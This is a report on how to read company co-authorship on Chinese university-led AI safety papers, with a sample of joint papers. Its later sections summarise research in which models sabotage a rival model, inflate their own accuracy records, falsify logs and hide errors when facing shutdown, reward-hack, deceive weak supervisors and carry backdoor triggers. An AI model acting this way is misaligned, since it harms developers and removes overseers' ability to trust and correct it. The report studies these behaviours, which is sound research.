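# Chinese AI companies as co-authors of university-led safety research

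## The institutions, and what an author list records

Most Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI comes from universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, found in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that the leading research groups were mainly at universities. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, reached the same view after two weeks in the country in July 2026, as he reports in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). Yet technology companies' names regularly appear on the papers. For example, researchers at Peking University had co-authors from WeChat AI, a research unit of the internet company Tencent, on a study of how an attacker could plant hidden triggers in AI agents. A company's name on such a paper might reflect months of staff time, the use of its computers, a student's internship or very little. Telling these apart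 requires some knowledge of the institutions and of the conventions for listing authors and their affiliations.

### The companies

A frontier company trains general-purpose AI models near the leading edge. Nine Chinese firms fit this definition: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The American research firm SemiAnalysis chose the same nine for a review of 857 model releases, which The Indian Express covered in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

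Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies that make AI models alongside many other businesses. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. Tencent runs WeChat and makes Hunyuan, and the search company Baidu makes Ernie.

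The other five are younger and do little besides AI. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, began hiring language-model researchers only after the success of ChatGPT. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, MiniMax the M series and StepFun the Step series. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University. It signed the voluntary safety commitments from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

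Other sources choose different companies. The Stanford analysis that The Decoder summarised also lists Huawei, Baichuan and 01.AI. Ant Group, a payments company in which Alibaba holds about a third of the shares, is also outside the nine. Some counts would include a paper from Ant as an Alibaba paper, and others would not. Affiliations also vary within the big groups. An Alibaba researcher may sign as "Alibaba Group", "Alibaba Cloud", "Tongyi Lab" or "Qwen Team", and only "Qwen Team" clearly places the researcher among the people who train the main model.

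### The universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Peking University and Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious universities, are neighbours in Beijing. Fudan University is in Shanghai. Yang Yaodong at Peking has written on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in ways that benefit people. Huang Minlie leads a group at Tsinghua that works on conversational AI and its safety. Fudan's language-processing group has published on unlearning (removing selected knowledge from a trained model), watermarks for machine-written text, and what can go wrong when models use software tools.

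Tsinghua also has a political role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls it the nucleus of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China in dealings with other countries' AI safety institutes. Peking University is also a member. None of the eight founding members is a company.

Funding partly explains this concentration in universities. Independent safety organisations in China have almost no money, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, and graduates who want to work on AI safety have few options besides an underfunded doctorate.

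Shanghai AI Laboratory is harder to classify. The city's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020, according to China Services Info's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (2020). It describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute", a label Chinese policy uses for research bodies with their own legal standing, several funding sources and freer hiring rules than traditional state institutes. LabIndex's *Shanghai AI Lab* names the Shanghai municipal government as its founder, in partnership with Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company SenseTime, and puts its yearly budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan (roughly $700 million to $1.1 billion). LabIndex is an unsigned directory, so the budget figure is a rough guess at best. The state backing is not in doubt, since MERICS's *Profile* and IAPS's *Chinese AI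 Safety Institute Counterparts*, both from think tanks that study Chinese AI policy, describe the laboratory as state-backed.

It is not a company, because it does not exist to earn a profit. Its main aims, according to IAPS, are to support the Chinese AI industry and to make technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its stated focus. Nor is it a university, since it awards no degrees of its own, although doctoral students from universities work there. It does a good deal of what both do, however. It trains its own large models, the Intern series, and it publishes safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In 2025 it also issued a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, which it wrote with Concordia AI, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes. (Concordia AI is therefore a partner of one of the institutions whose output it counts, which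 is worth remembering when its figures come up.)

The laboratory's leaders have also worked in both industry and academia. Zhou Bowen, director since July 2024, worked at IBM and then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com, and he is also a professor at Tsinghua. Tang Xiao'ou, who led the laboratory before him, was both the founder of SenseTime and a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which had a joint project with the laboratory. Sorting institutions only into industry and academia means putting the laboratory in one or the other, and LabIndex lists it as "academic". Singer and colleagues give government-backed research centres their own category, separate from universities and ministry bodies. That seems the better choice, and this report uses the term "state-backed laboratory" for such a centre.

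### How to read the names

A machine-learning paper lists its authors' names under the title, with small raised numbers linking each name to the author's affiliations, which are one or more institutions. A joint paper has at least one company affiliation and at least one from a university or a state-backed laboratory.

Author order has meaning only by custom. The first author, often a doctoral student, has usually done most of the experiments and much of the writing. The last author is usually the supervisor, a professor or team leader who shaped the project or found its funding. People in the middle did less, or did something specific such as collecting data or arranging computing time, and readers can't tell which from their position. A joint paper is university-led if its first and senior authors belong to a university.

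Concordia AI built its list of leading Chinese safety groups on this custom. It treated the last two or three names on each paper in its database as "anchor" authors because they "likely guided the research". A group made the list if at least one member had anchored three or more frontier safety papers, and 11 groups qualified. The method is reasonable when the last few authors share an employer, but on a joint paper they may not. The final name might be the student's professor and the one before it the student's manager at a company. Both institutions then get credit, and nobody outside the project knows who made the decisions. On a paper with only three authors, the rule can also count the first author as an anchor. Some papers do not follow the custom. Theoretical papers often list authors alphabetically, as do many of the long technical reports that companies publish about their models.

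Besides the order, there are marks that the authors add themselves:

- An asterisk often means "equal contribution". This can matter a great deal on a joint paper, because a student and a company engineer may share first place. It is an explicit claim, but an outsider has no way to test it.
- An envelope symbol or an e-mail address marks the corresponding author, formally the person who answers questions about the paper. In China the mark has a further value, since many universities reserve most of the credit for first and corresponding authors when they hire and promote, and a paper may have two or three. Anyone can check whose address it is. That this person led the research is an inference.
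- Two raised numbers after a name show a double affiliation. The author might be a student on an internship, a professor with a company post or an engineer taking a doctorate. A reader can check both institutions against staff pages, but will not learn from the paper's front page which of them paid for the work.
- A footnote may state that an author did the work during an internship at a company. This is the most informative of the marks, because it ties a person to a place and a period, and the company could confirm or deny it. Its absence proves little. Authors generally decide for themselves whether to add one.

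A hypothetical paper has five authors. The first is a Fudan doctoral student who also lists ByteDance as an affiliation, with a footnote about an internship there. The next three are two more Fudan students and a ByteDance engineer, and the last is the first student's professor, who is also the corresponding author. Most readers would call this a university-led joint paper, probably correctly. The front page shows that ByteDance employed one author and hosted another as an intern, but not whether the engineer proposed the topic, provided computing power or read a draft. Some papers include a statement of who did what, which would answer these questions, but most machine-learning papers do not.

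An affiliation identifies an author's employer, not the country where the author works. Concordia AI included ByteDance's Responsible AI team among its 11 Chinese groups but left it off the chart of their locations, because the researchers who did the safety work were in the United States. Large counts also depend on software that misses some affiliations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) describes one such tracker, which searches for a fixed list of organisations on each paper's first page and in the opening part of its acknowledgements. Its builders estimate that it misses around 10% of affiliations, for instance when a mentor's organisation appears only in an appendix.

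### What counts as a safety paper

Frontier safety research is technical work on severe misuse of highly capable AI models or on loss of control over them. It includes testing whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon and studying whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being evaluated. It does not include content moderation or data protection. Concordia AI's database uses a similar but not identical definition. It excludes the security of data and of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Its totals may be too high because it includes watermarking and deepfake detection, which have little to do with large-scale misuse or loss of control, and too low because it excludes safety papers about smaller models.

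The boundary is harder to see in Chinese because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina points out that the same word appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security" in *ChinAI #343*, and Concordia AI does the same where the context leaves the meaning open. When a Chinese company announces a paper on AI *anquan*, an English reader who sees only the word "safety" may therefore misjudge what the paper is about.

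The subject is often political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions that a key body in the drafting of China's AI safety standards had helped to write. Some test whether a model identifies advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. Of the 17 firms that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, 10 gave input on the standards. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among the 17 signatories, according to AI Frontiers.

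A single product can also cover different meanings of *anquan*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, runs an evaluation platform named Fangsheng that scores models for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". IAPS found that one of Fangsheng's benchmarks apparently also tests whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which is much closer to concerns about loss of control. Elsewhere *anquan* means protection against hackers. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Tsinghua and Ant Group produced a five-layer security framework for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Such work mainly addresses outside attackers rather than the model's own conduct, though one could argue for including it because a hijacked agent can do serious damage.

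The SemiAnalysis review shows how much the definition matters. SemiAnalysis counted any published result about a specific model's harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It found such results for 31 of the 857 releases. When it looked instead for public tests of a frontier text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, it found none from any major Chinese developer.

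Papers that sound like ordinary engineering can also bear on safety. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, which a search for "safety" in titles could easily miss. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the paper concludes reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, is an inevitable result of sustained training towards an imperfect objective. OpenAI has named the same problem as a main reason its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026.

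## Three readings of a company's name on a university paper

Alibaba's paper on reward hacking came from its own Qwen team, so the research is clearly Alibaba's. A paper from a Peking University group with co-authors at WeChat AI is harder to attribute. There are roughly three ways to read it. The company-work view is that firms do real safety research with university partners, and that people who credit each paper to its lead author overlook this work. The academic view is that the research belongs to the university, and the company supplies an intern, computing power, data or a name. The conduct view is that author lists are weak evidence either way, because a company's safety effort shows in how it trains, tests and releases its models.

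Few people have argued for any of these readings about joint papers specifically. Most of the writers below were discussing where Chinese safety research happens or how careful Chinese companies are, so applying their remarks to joint papers requires a further inference.

### The company-work view

This view is a reconstruction. Its parts are familiar, but no published statement of the whole has come to light, though someone may have made the case in Chinese. It runs as follows:

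1. On at least some university-led safety papers, people on a company's payroll do a substantial part of the research. They propose the question, build the system or run the experiments.
2. They do this because the company wants the research, and not only as a private interest.
3. People who count papers by lead author give the credit to the university.
4. So the usual tallies understate how much safety research the companies do.

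The closest published remark to this reading comes from Labenz, who told listeners of The Cognitive Revolution that most of the research comes from universities, that some comes from companies, and that there are "definitely academic industry collaborations as well". This is much weaker than claiming that the collaborations are company research under another name.

One reason a company would publish with a university rather than alone is that the experts are at universities. According to Labenz, Chinese universities do the work that safety nonprofits do in the United States. A company that wanted to know whether its agents deceive the people testing them would look to a university for help.

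A better argument is that the university researchers need the credit more. The way many Chinese universities hire and promote gives both the student and the professor a strong reason to want the first and corresponding author places, while an engineer on a company salary has less to gain from them. If the partners settle the order partly on that basis, company staff will tend to appear in the middle of the list even when they did half the work, and a count by lead author will consistently understate the companies' contribution. This would explain a pattern that otherwise looks like evidence against the view, but it also makes the view harder to refute, since a defender could explain away almost any author order.

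Premise 2 is the weakest. Labenz met senior leaders of one large technology company, including its general counsel and its head of AI security, who insisted that they care about catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons. They also have an AI agent that sends them a daily report on the American safety debate. If they meant it, the company would probably be doing some research on those risks, but that research could be unpublished internal work rather than joint papers. An engineer can also join a paper simply because a former supervisor asked.

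If the company-work view is right, the joint papers should deal with problems in the company's own products. The same company team should appear repeatedly over several years, with more than one university. Some company authors should come from the teams that train the main models, and some should share first authorship or be listed among the last authors. Where a paper includes a statement of who did what, it should show that company staff designed or ran experiments. Dividing each paper's credit among its authors should raise the companies' share noticeably.

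### The academic view

Most outside observers, including Labenz, start from a similar view. In *China-related AI safety and governance*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours names Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab as "major academic labs" that now publish on frontier systems. Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, writing in AI Frontiers, describe Tsinghua as a top producer of safety-related research. A commenter on Logogram, a newsletter on Chinese AI, thought that most discussion of safety takes place in academia or in "academic adjacent" labs and startups, and gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) as the example.

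ChinaTalk puts more weight on the state's role. It points out that China's largest AI safety institutions are government bodies or have government backing, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory alone accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database. The laboratory's papers are not company research, though whether they count as academic depends on how one classifies the laboratory.

These sources describe where the field is. They do not discuss what a company contributes to a joint paper, so the middle premises here are an addition:

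1. Professors and their students, along with staff at state-backed laboratories, choose the questions in Chinese safety research.
2. They are often short of things that companies have, such as computing power, user data, access to large models and paid positions for students.
3. Whoever supplies one of these tends to get a place among the authors, or the student adds the company as a second affiliation.
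4. So companies' names would appear on safety papers even if the companies had no interest in safety.

This view is appealing because it assumes so little. Ordinary academic life would produce the joint papers even if the company had no safety programme. According to ChinaTalk, even graduates who care about AI safety are expected to get a "real" job eventually, and an internship at Alibaba or Tencent is a sensible step towards one. A student who interns there while finishing a safety paper may well put the company's name on it, even if they were hired to improve a shopping assistant.

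Corporate giving is also normal in China. Companies supplied 77% of charitable donations there in 2023, against 7% in the United States, according to ChinaTalk. Much of the Chinese money went to health and education, and the figure doesn't measure loans of computing power. But it makes it less surprising that a company would support someone else's project without directing it.

The academic view is hard to apply to people who work for both a university and a company. Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that the RealAI post gives him some incentive to stress safety. If someone in that position proposes a project, there may be no correct answer as to whether the university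 or the company chose the question. The same difficulty applies to Z.ai as a whole, since the firm began at Tsinghua.

The company-work and academic views also differ on what it means to "do" safety research. Suppose a company provides the large amount of computing power an experiment needs. On the company-work view, this is a contribution to safety, since the company could have used the machines for something else. On the academic view, it depends on whether anyone at the company approved the loan because of the subject. If a manager would have approved it just as readily for a paper about translation, the company was supporting a university, not pursuing safety. That seems the right test, but outsiders can rarely apply it.

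If the academic reading is correct, the topic of a joint paper should follow from the professor's earlier work. The professor should stay the same from paper to paper, while the company changes with each student's internship. First authors should mostly be students, with company staff in the middle of the list. The experiments should use models that anyone can download, because a company that only lends its name would not give researchers access to its unreleased models. If every company withdrew, the universities should keep publishing much the same research, perhaps with smaller experiments.

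### The conduct view

Some analysts use evidence other than author lists. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reads the companies' own technical papers to see what the companies admit about misbehaving agents. SemiAnalysis, in the review that The Indian Express covered, relied on published test results. For Elmgren, Singer and Guest, a key indicator is whether Chinese developers keep the safety commitments they have signed.

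The companies describe their efforts in similar terms. According to Mint's *how is China guarding its AI models?*, DeepSeek cites adversarial testing during development and safety data in training, and Tencent cites a framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. Alibaba's Qwen lists principles such as reliability and human oversight. Mint's summary does not mention research with universities.

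None of these people set out to argue about authorship, but their approach fits an argument of this kind:

1. People publish safety papers for several reasons, and reducing risk is only one of them.
2. Much of what a company does to make a model safer never becomes a paper.
3. So a company with many joint papers may release models carelessly, and a company with none may release them with care.
4. So anyone who wants to know how seriously a company takes safety should look at its models and how it releases them.

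Logogram supports the first premise, calling it plausible that some Chinese experts publish on AI safety largely to be seen as members of a far-sighted global elite. It suggests this motive is most likely among people who came to the subject recently and have done little of substance on it. The remark covers only some individual scientists, but companies have comparable motives, such as attracting recruits or pleasing regulators.

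The second premise is easy to accept, because Chinese AI companies take safety measures that an author list would not reveal. Labenz saw Chinese chatbots begin an answer and then withdraw it, which suggests that a separate monitor was checking the output. Before launch, companies must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions used to check that a model refuses what it should but still answers normal requests. Tencent also reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, according to the reporters Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

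However, a company's conduct can be as ambiguous as its name on a paper. Tencent acted after the Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, so it may have been worried about the rule, the risk or both. ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, but the work listed in TechNode's *bytedance reportedly forms new ai data and safety department* (2026) is mostly finding, generating and cleaning training data, so the department's name may reveal little about the company's safety work.

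Much of the relevant conduct is also not public. Colville finds that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis itself warned that finding no published result does not prove that a company ran no test. Even signed commitments are open to dispute. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A reader replied beneath the article that DeepSeek and other companies had already disclosed how they were implementing a separate set of domestic commitments.

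The conduct view is a better reason to treat joint papers with caution than to ignore them, since they are still evidence, though weak, about a company's safeguards. A company whose engineers have spent two years on papers about jailbreaks at least employs people who understand jailbreaks, and that makes better safeguards somewhat more likely.

If the conduct view is right, a company's number of joint papers should be a poor guide to how carefully it releases models. What the company stands to lose should matter more. Labenz had the impression that established technology groups, which have profitable businesses to protect, pay more attention to safety than startups racing to catch up. A company should also tend to change its practices after regulators act, whatever its researchers have been publishing.

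### Four questions that divide the views

The three views are partly compatible. A company might do half the work on one paper and lend an intern to the next, and someone who distrusts author lists could accept both descriptions. The views conflict on four questions.

1. **What do the joint papers study?** Many topics will not settle much, because a paper on resisting jailbreaks could suit a professor's agenda and a company's needs equally well. A study that required access to an unreleased model or a live product would favour the company-work view. If the papers turn out to be mostly about content moderation, they would add little to the companies' record on frontier safety, whoever wrote them.
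2. **Who did the work?** The company-work and academic views differ most sharply on this. Author order cannot decide it, since both views can explain why company staff appear in the middle. Internship footnotes, contribution statements and the authors' careers are more useful.
3. **Does a fair count change the comparison with the West?** Chinese companies might gain from a rule that divides credit among authors, but Western companies write papers with universities too, and the same rule would apply to them. For the comparison to change, Chinese companies would have to gain more.
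4. **Do the results reach the companies' models?** For the conduct view, this matters most. A company can take part in good research and never use it, or adopt a method from a paper it had nothing to do with. But if a method appeared first in a joint paper and then in the same company's next model, the company-work view would gain its best evidence, and author lists would look more informative than the conduct view allows.

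## Safety papers that companies and universities have written together

A sample of thirteen joint papers gives some idea of what companies and universities study together. Eight have at least one author from the nine frontier companies, and the other five involve other firms, including Ant Group and Microsoft. Ten of the thirteen come from lists that Concordia AI has published, and the other three come from searches.

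The sample is not random, and it probably underrepresents joint papers about ordinary content moderation because Concordia AI focuses on frontier risks. It is also very small compared with Concordia AI's database, which held more than 700 papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

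Only four of the nine frontier companies appear:

- Tencent is on four papers. Staff at WeChat, its messaging service, joined a group at Renmin University in Beijing for *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) and a Tsinghua group for *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A Tencent researcher contributed to a Peking University survey, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The fourth is the Peking University study of hidden triggers in AI agents.
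- Alibaba is on three. Three of its staff contributed to the same Peking survey, and the company worked with Renmin and Zhejiang University on *Safe-SAIL*. It also appears to have led *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).
- ByteDance is on *SafeSci*, with Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- StepFun is on *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which researchers in Bulgaria led.

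The search found no papers from Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax, but this is very weak evidence that none exist, because it included only one query each for Moonshot and MiniMax and none for the other three. It would be surprising if Z.ai had never written a safety paper with Tsinghua, the university it grew out of. According to AI Safety in China, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with the legal scholars behind two draft AI laws. In it, they urge Chinese developers to be more open about how they make frontier systems safe. The article is not in the sample because it covers regulation rather than technical research.

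The table lists the eight papers co-written by a frontier company. For *SafeSci*, *Safe-SAIL* and the Peking study, the institutions come from Concordia AI's lists, which do not match people to institutions. A dash marks a detail missing from the available listings.

| Paper | Company | University or laboratory | First author | Last two authors | Internship footnote | Topic | Company's own model studied? |
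|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeSci*, March 2026 | ByteDance | Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | — | — | — | Safety tests in scientific fields | — |
| *The Missing Half*, February 2026 | Tencent | Tsinghua, National University of Singapore | Tsinghua | Tsinghua, Singapore | None | Harmful behaviour during training | No |
| *AI Deception*, November 2025 | Alibaba, Tencent | Peking and many others | Peking | Authors grouped by role; corresponding author at Peking | None | Survey of deception | No |
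| *Safe-SAIL*, September 2025 | Alibaba | Renmin, Zhejiang | — | — | — | Interpretability | — |
| *Oyster-I*, September 2025 | Alibaba | Tsinghua, Fudan, Nanyang Technological University | Alibaba | — | — | Helping vulnerable users safely | — |
| *Reward Shaping*, February 2025 | StepFun | INSAIT (Sofia), Berkeley, Fudan | INSAIT | Fudan, INSAIT | None | Alignment training | No |
| *Super(ficial)-alignment*, June 2024 | Tencent | Renmin | Renmin | Renmin | None | Deception of weak supervisors | No |
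| Study of agent backdoors, by May 2024 | Tencent | Peking | — | — | — | Security of agents | — |

Yingshui Tan of Alibaba contributed to the Peking survey, and the same name is near the end of the author list of *Oyster-I*. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua also seems to be on both. *The Missing Half* and *Super(ficial)-alignment* each have three authors from Tencent's WeChat, but none of them is on both papers.

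Universities wrote five papers with other firms. Tsinghua worked with Ant Group on the security framework for OpenClaw, with the startup 01.AI on testing AI search agents, and with RealAI on image attacks. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications worked with China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, on agents that break rules to finish a task. The University of Science and Technology of China worked with Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, on the misuse of AI in chemistry.

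Joint papers seem to be a small part of the field. Three issues of AI Safety in China, two from late 2025 and one from spring 2026, list 26 technical papers in their research sections. Three of these papers include a frontier company among the listed institutions, two include another company, and eight include Shanghai AI Laboratory. The figures may be higher, since the newsletter shortens some lists of institutions to "et al".

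### Harmful behaviour and reward hacking in training

*The Missing Half* is the joint paper most clearly about loss of control. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In coding tasks, the model writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes a set of tests. But the program can also do other things when it runs, such as deleting a file, and these don't affect the reward.

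Zhang and colleagues asked whether models would slip harmful code into their programs when nothing in the reward encouraged it. They distinguished this from reward hacking, which targets the reward itself.

The researchers gave models ordinary programming problems along with a system prompt, a block of background text. In one example, the prompt includes a complaint from a developer named Bob that another team's new model will make his achievements worthless, as well as the location where that model is stored. The model being trained solves the programming problem but also deletes the other team's model. Other prompts appealed to self-preservation, for instance with a warning that the developers might abandon a model that performed badly.

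The researchers defined five levels of risk according to how little encouragement the model needs:

1. The prompt tells the model to do something harmful.
2. The prompt hints at it.
3. The prompt gives only background information.
4. The background information is in files that the model may come across.
5. The model learned the background information in an earlier stage of training.

For the first three levels they wrote 108 prompts, 36 for each. Automated checks looked for ten kinds of harm, from falsifying a record of the model's accuracy to sending secret data to an outside server. A prompt counted as risky if any harm occurred at least once during the training run. The results, as percentages averaged over the ten kinds of harm, were:

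| Model | Instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (8B) | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 72.2 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |

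The 74.4% highlighted in the paper's abstract is an outlier, since no other model scored above 30% when it had only background information. The two Qwen models that reason step by step ("thinking" in the table) scored far lower than the same models without that step, though the researchers ran the reasoning models only once because of the computing required. The scores don't measure how often a model misbehaved, because one harmful program in a run was enough to count.

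Still, every model did something harmful at least occasionally without being told to. Zhang and colleagues also found harmful behaviour at the two highest levels and when several models trained side by side. In one case, three models competed for a place in the next stage of development. The two weaker ones inflated their own recorded accuracy, and the strongest lowered a rival's.

Tencent, like any company that trains coding models, has reason to care about this. But the eight models tested came from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and anyone can download them, so the experiments didn't require access to anything inside Tencent. The academic view predicts this, although a company might well want the answer without offering its own model for the test.

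The StepFun paper is about reward hacking. Developers often train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. The reward model is imperfect, so a chatbot trained too heavily to raise its score may write long, repetitive answers that score well but aren't helpful.

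Fu and colleagues tried to prevent this by compressing the score. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses this formula:

reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score for the chatbot's new answer, and r_ref is its score for a reference answer to the same question. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reward is 0.5 if the two answers score the same and 0.88 if the new answer scores two points higher. Increasing the lead from six points to eight raises the reward only from 0.9975 to 0.9997. The chatbot therefore gains a lot from modest improvements but almost nothing from extreme scores, which are the most likely to reflect a flaw in the reward model.

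Under a standard model of preferences, the result is the probability that the reward model would rank the new answer above the reference. Keeping rewards within fixed limits also helps because many training methods use a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable.

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained version's answers with those from before reinforcement learning, so a 50% win rate would mean no change. With the raw score as the reward, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, and its answers were more than twice as long as before. Four of the seven alternative methods did about as badly, while Preference as Reward won 70.8%.

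That is a large improvement over the raw score, but a much simpler method reached 67.0% by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest seen so far. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, a training algorithm from DeepSeek that has no critic.

The third, fourth and fifth of the paper's seven authors list StepFun as their affiliation. The first and last are at INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University. The paper dates from February 2025, but the current version cites work from 2026, so some authors may have changed employers in between. The experiments did not use any StepFun models.

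### Deception

The oldest of the four papers with full author details, *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studies what happens when an AI knows more than the people supervising it. It builds on an experiment by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a weak model to train a stronger one as a stand-in for humans training a superhuman AI. The strong model often did better than the weak one, but Yang and colleagues suspected that it might behave well only where the weak model could detect bad behavior.

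In their first set of experiments, the goal was to make a model harmless. They used pairs of answers from which the model had to pick the one people preferred. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a weak model on 4,000 pairs with correct labels.
2. The weak model labelled another 4,000 pairs, and the strong model learned from those labels.
3. They repeated the strong model's training with a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version the model earned a reward for harmful choices, and in another it also had to learn to be helpful.
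4. On a final 4,000 pairs, they looked for cases that the strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it.

Some new mistakes were inevitable, because the goals conflicted. What mattered was where they fell. The researchers treated a model as knowing a case if its confidence was above 75%, and they defined a deception score:

deception score = new mistakes on cases the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't / all new mistakes

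For instance, if the conflict caused 200 new mistakes and 60 were on cases that only the strong model could get right, the score would be 30%. Those 60 are the worrying mistakes, because the strong model could have avoided them and the weak model could not have caught them.

Yang and colleagues found such mistakes in almost all their experiments. The problem grew as the gap between the two models widened. It shrank somewhat when the weak model first trained a medium-sized model, which then trained the strong one.

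"Deception" may be too strong a word for this. Where the weak model is uncertain, its labels are close to 50-50, so they do little to counteract the conflicting goal when the strong model is trained. Mistakes could concentrate in those cases even if the strong model uses no information about what the weak model can detect. The finding would still matter for safety, since the weak model would miss the mistakes either way.

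Three of the eight authors, listed second, third and sixth, are at Tencent's WeChat, and the other five are at Renmin University. The experiments used GPT-2, Mistral, Llama and other models that anyone can download, but no Tencent models.

The Peking University survey defines deception without reference to intention. An AI's message is deceptive if three things are true:

- The person or system receiving it forms a belief that differs from the AI's own.
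- The receiver acts reasonably on that belief.
- The action benefits the AI, or could.

An agent that reported a failed test as a success to win approval would qualify, but an ordinary factual error would not, because the model gains nothing from it. The mistakes in *Super(ficial)-alignment* are a doubtful case, since the strong model's extra reward came from the conflicting goal regardless of what its teacher believed.

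According to the survey *AI Deception*, deception needs an incentive from training, enough capability, and a trigger such as weak supervision. The survey reviews ways to detect and reduce deception, and warns that current alignment methods may reward models for appearing aligned. It also claims that deception is so closely tied to advanced reasoning that removing it would damage the model's intelligence, but a review of other people's research can't establish that.

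The survey divides its authors by role into 11 senior advisers, seven project leads and core contributors, and 41 further contributors and technical advisers. The last group includes all four people from Alibaba and Tencent, two from Concordia AI, one from Microsoft Research and one who lists both Peking University and Anthropic. AI Safety in China describes the paper as led by Peking University, and the author list supports that.

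China Mobile's paper with Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested ten frontier models as agents in situations where only a malicious act would complete the task. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. An agent facing possible shutdown would falsify logs and hide its errors. Better reasoning did not reduce misbehaviour, although agents with better reasoning were more likely to break rules openly and justify it than to deceive. This seems at odds with the low scores of the reasoning models in *The Missing Half*, but *The Missing Half* studied much smaller models, and studied them during training.

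### Papers that a company or state-backed laboratory led

Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to have led *SafeSci*, since the newsletter AI Safety in China lists the laboratory first and ByteDance second. The paper evaluates how safely language models handle scientific questions. It is the only one of the laboratory's eight papers in those three issues for which the newsletter names a company.

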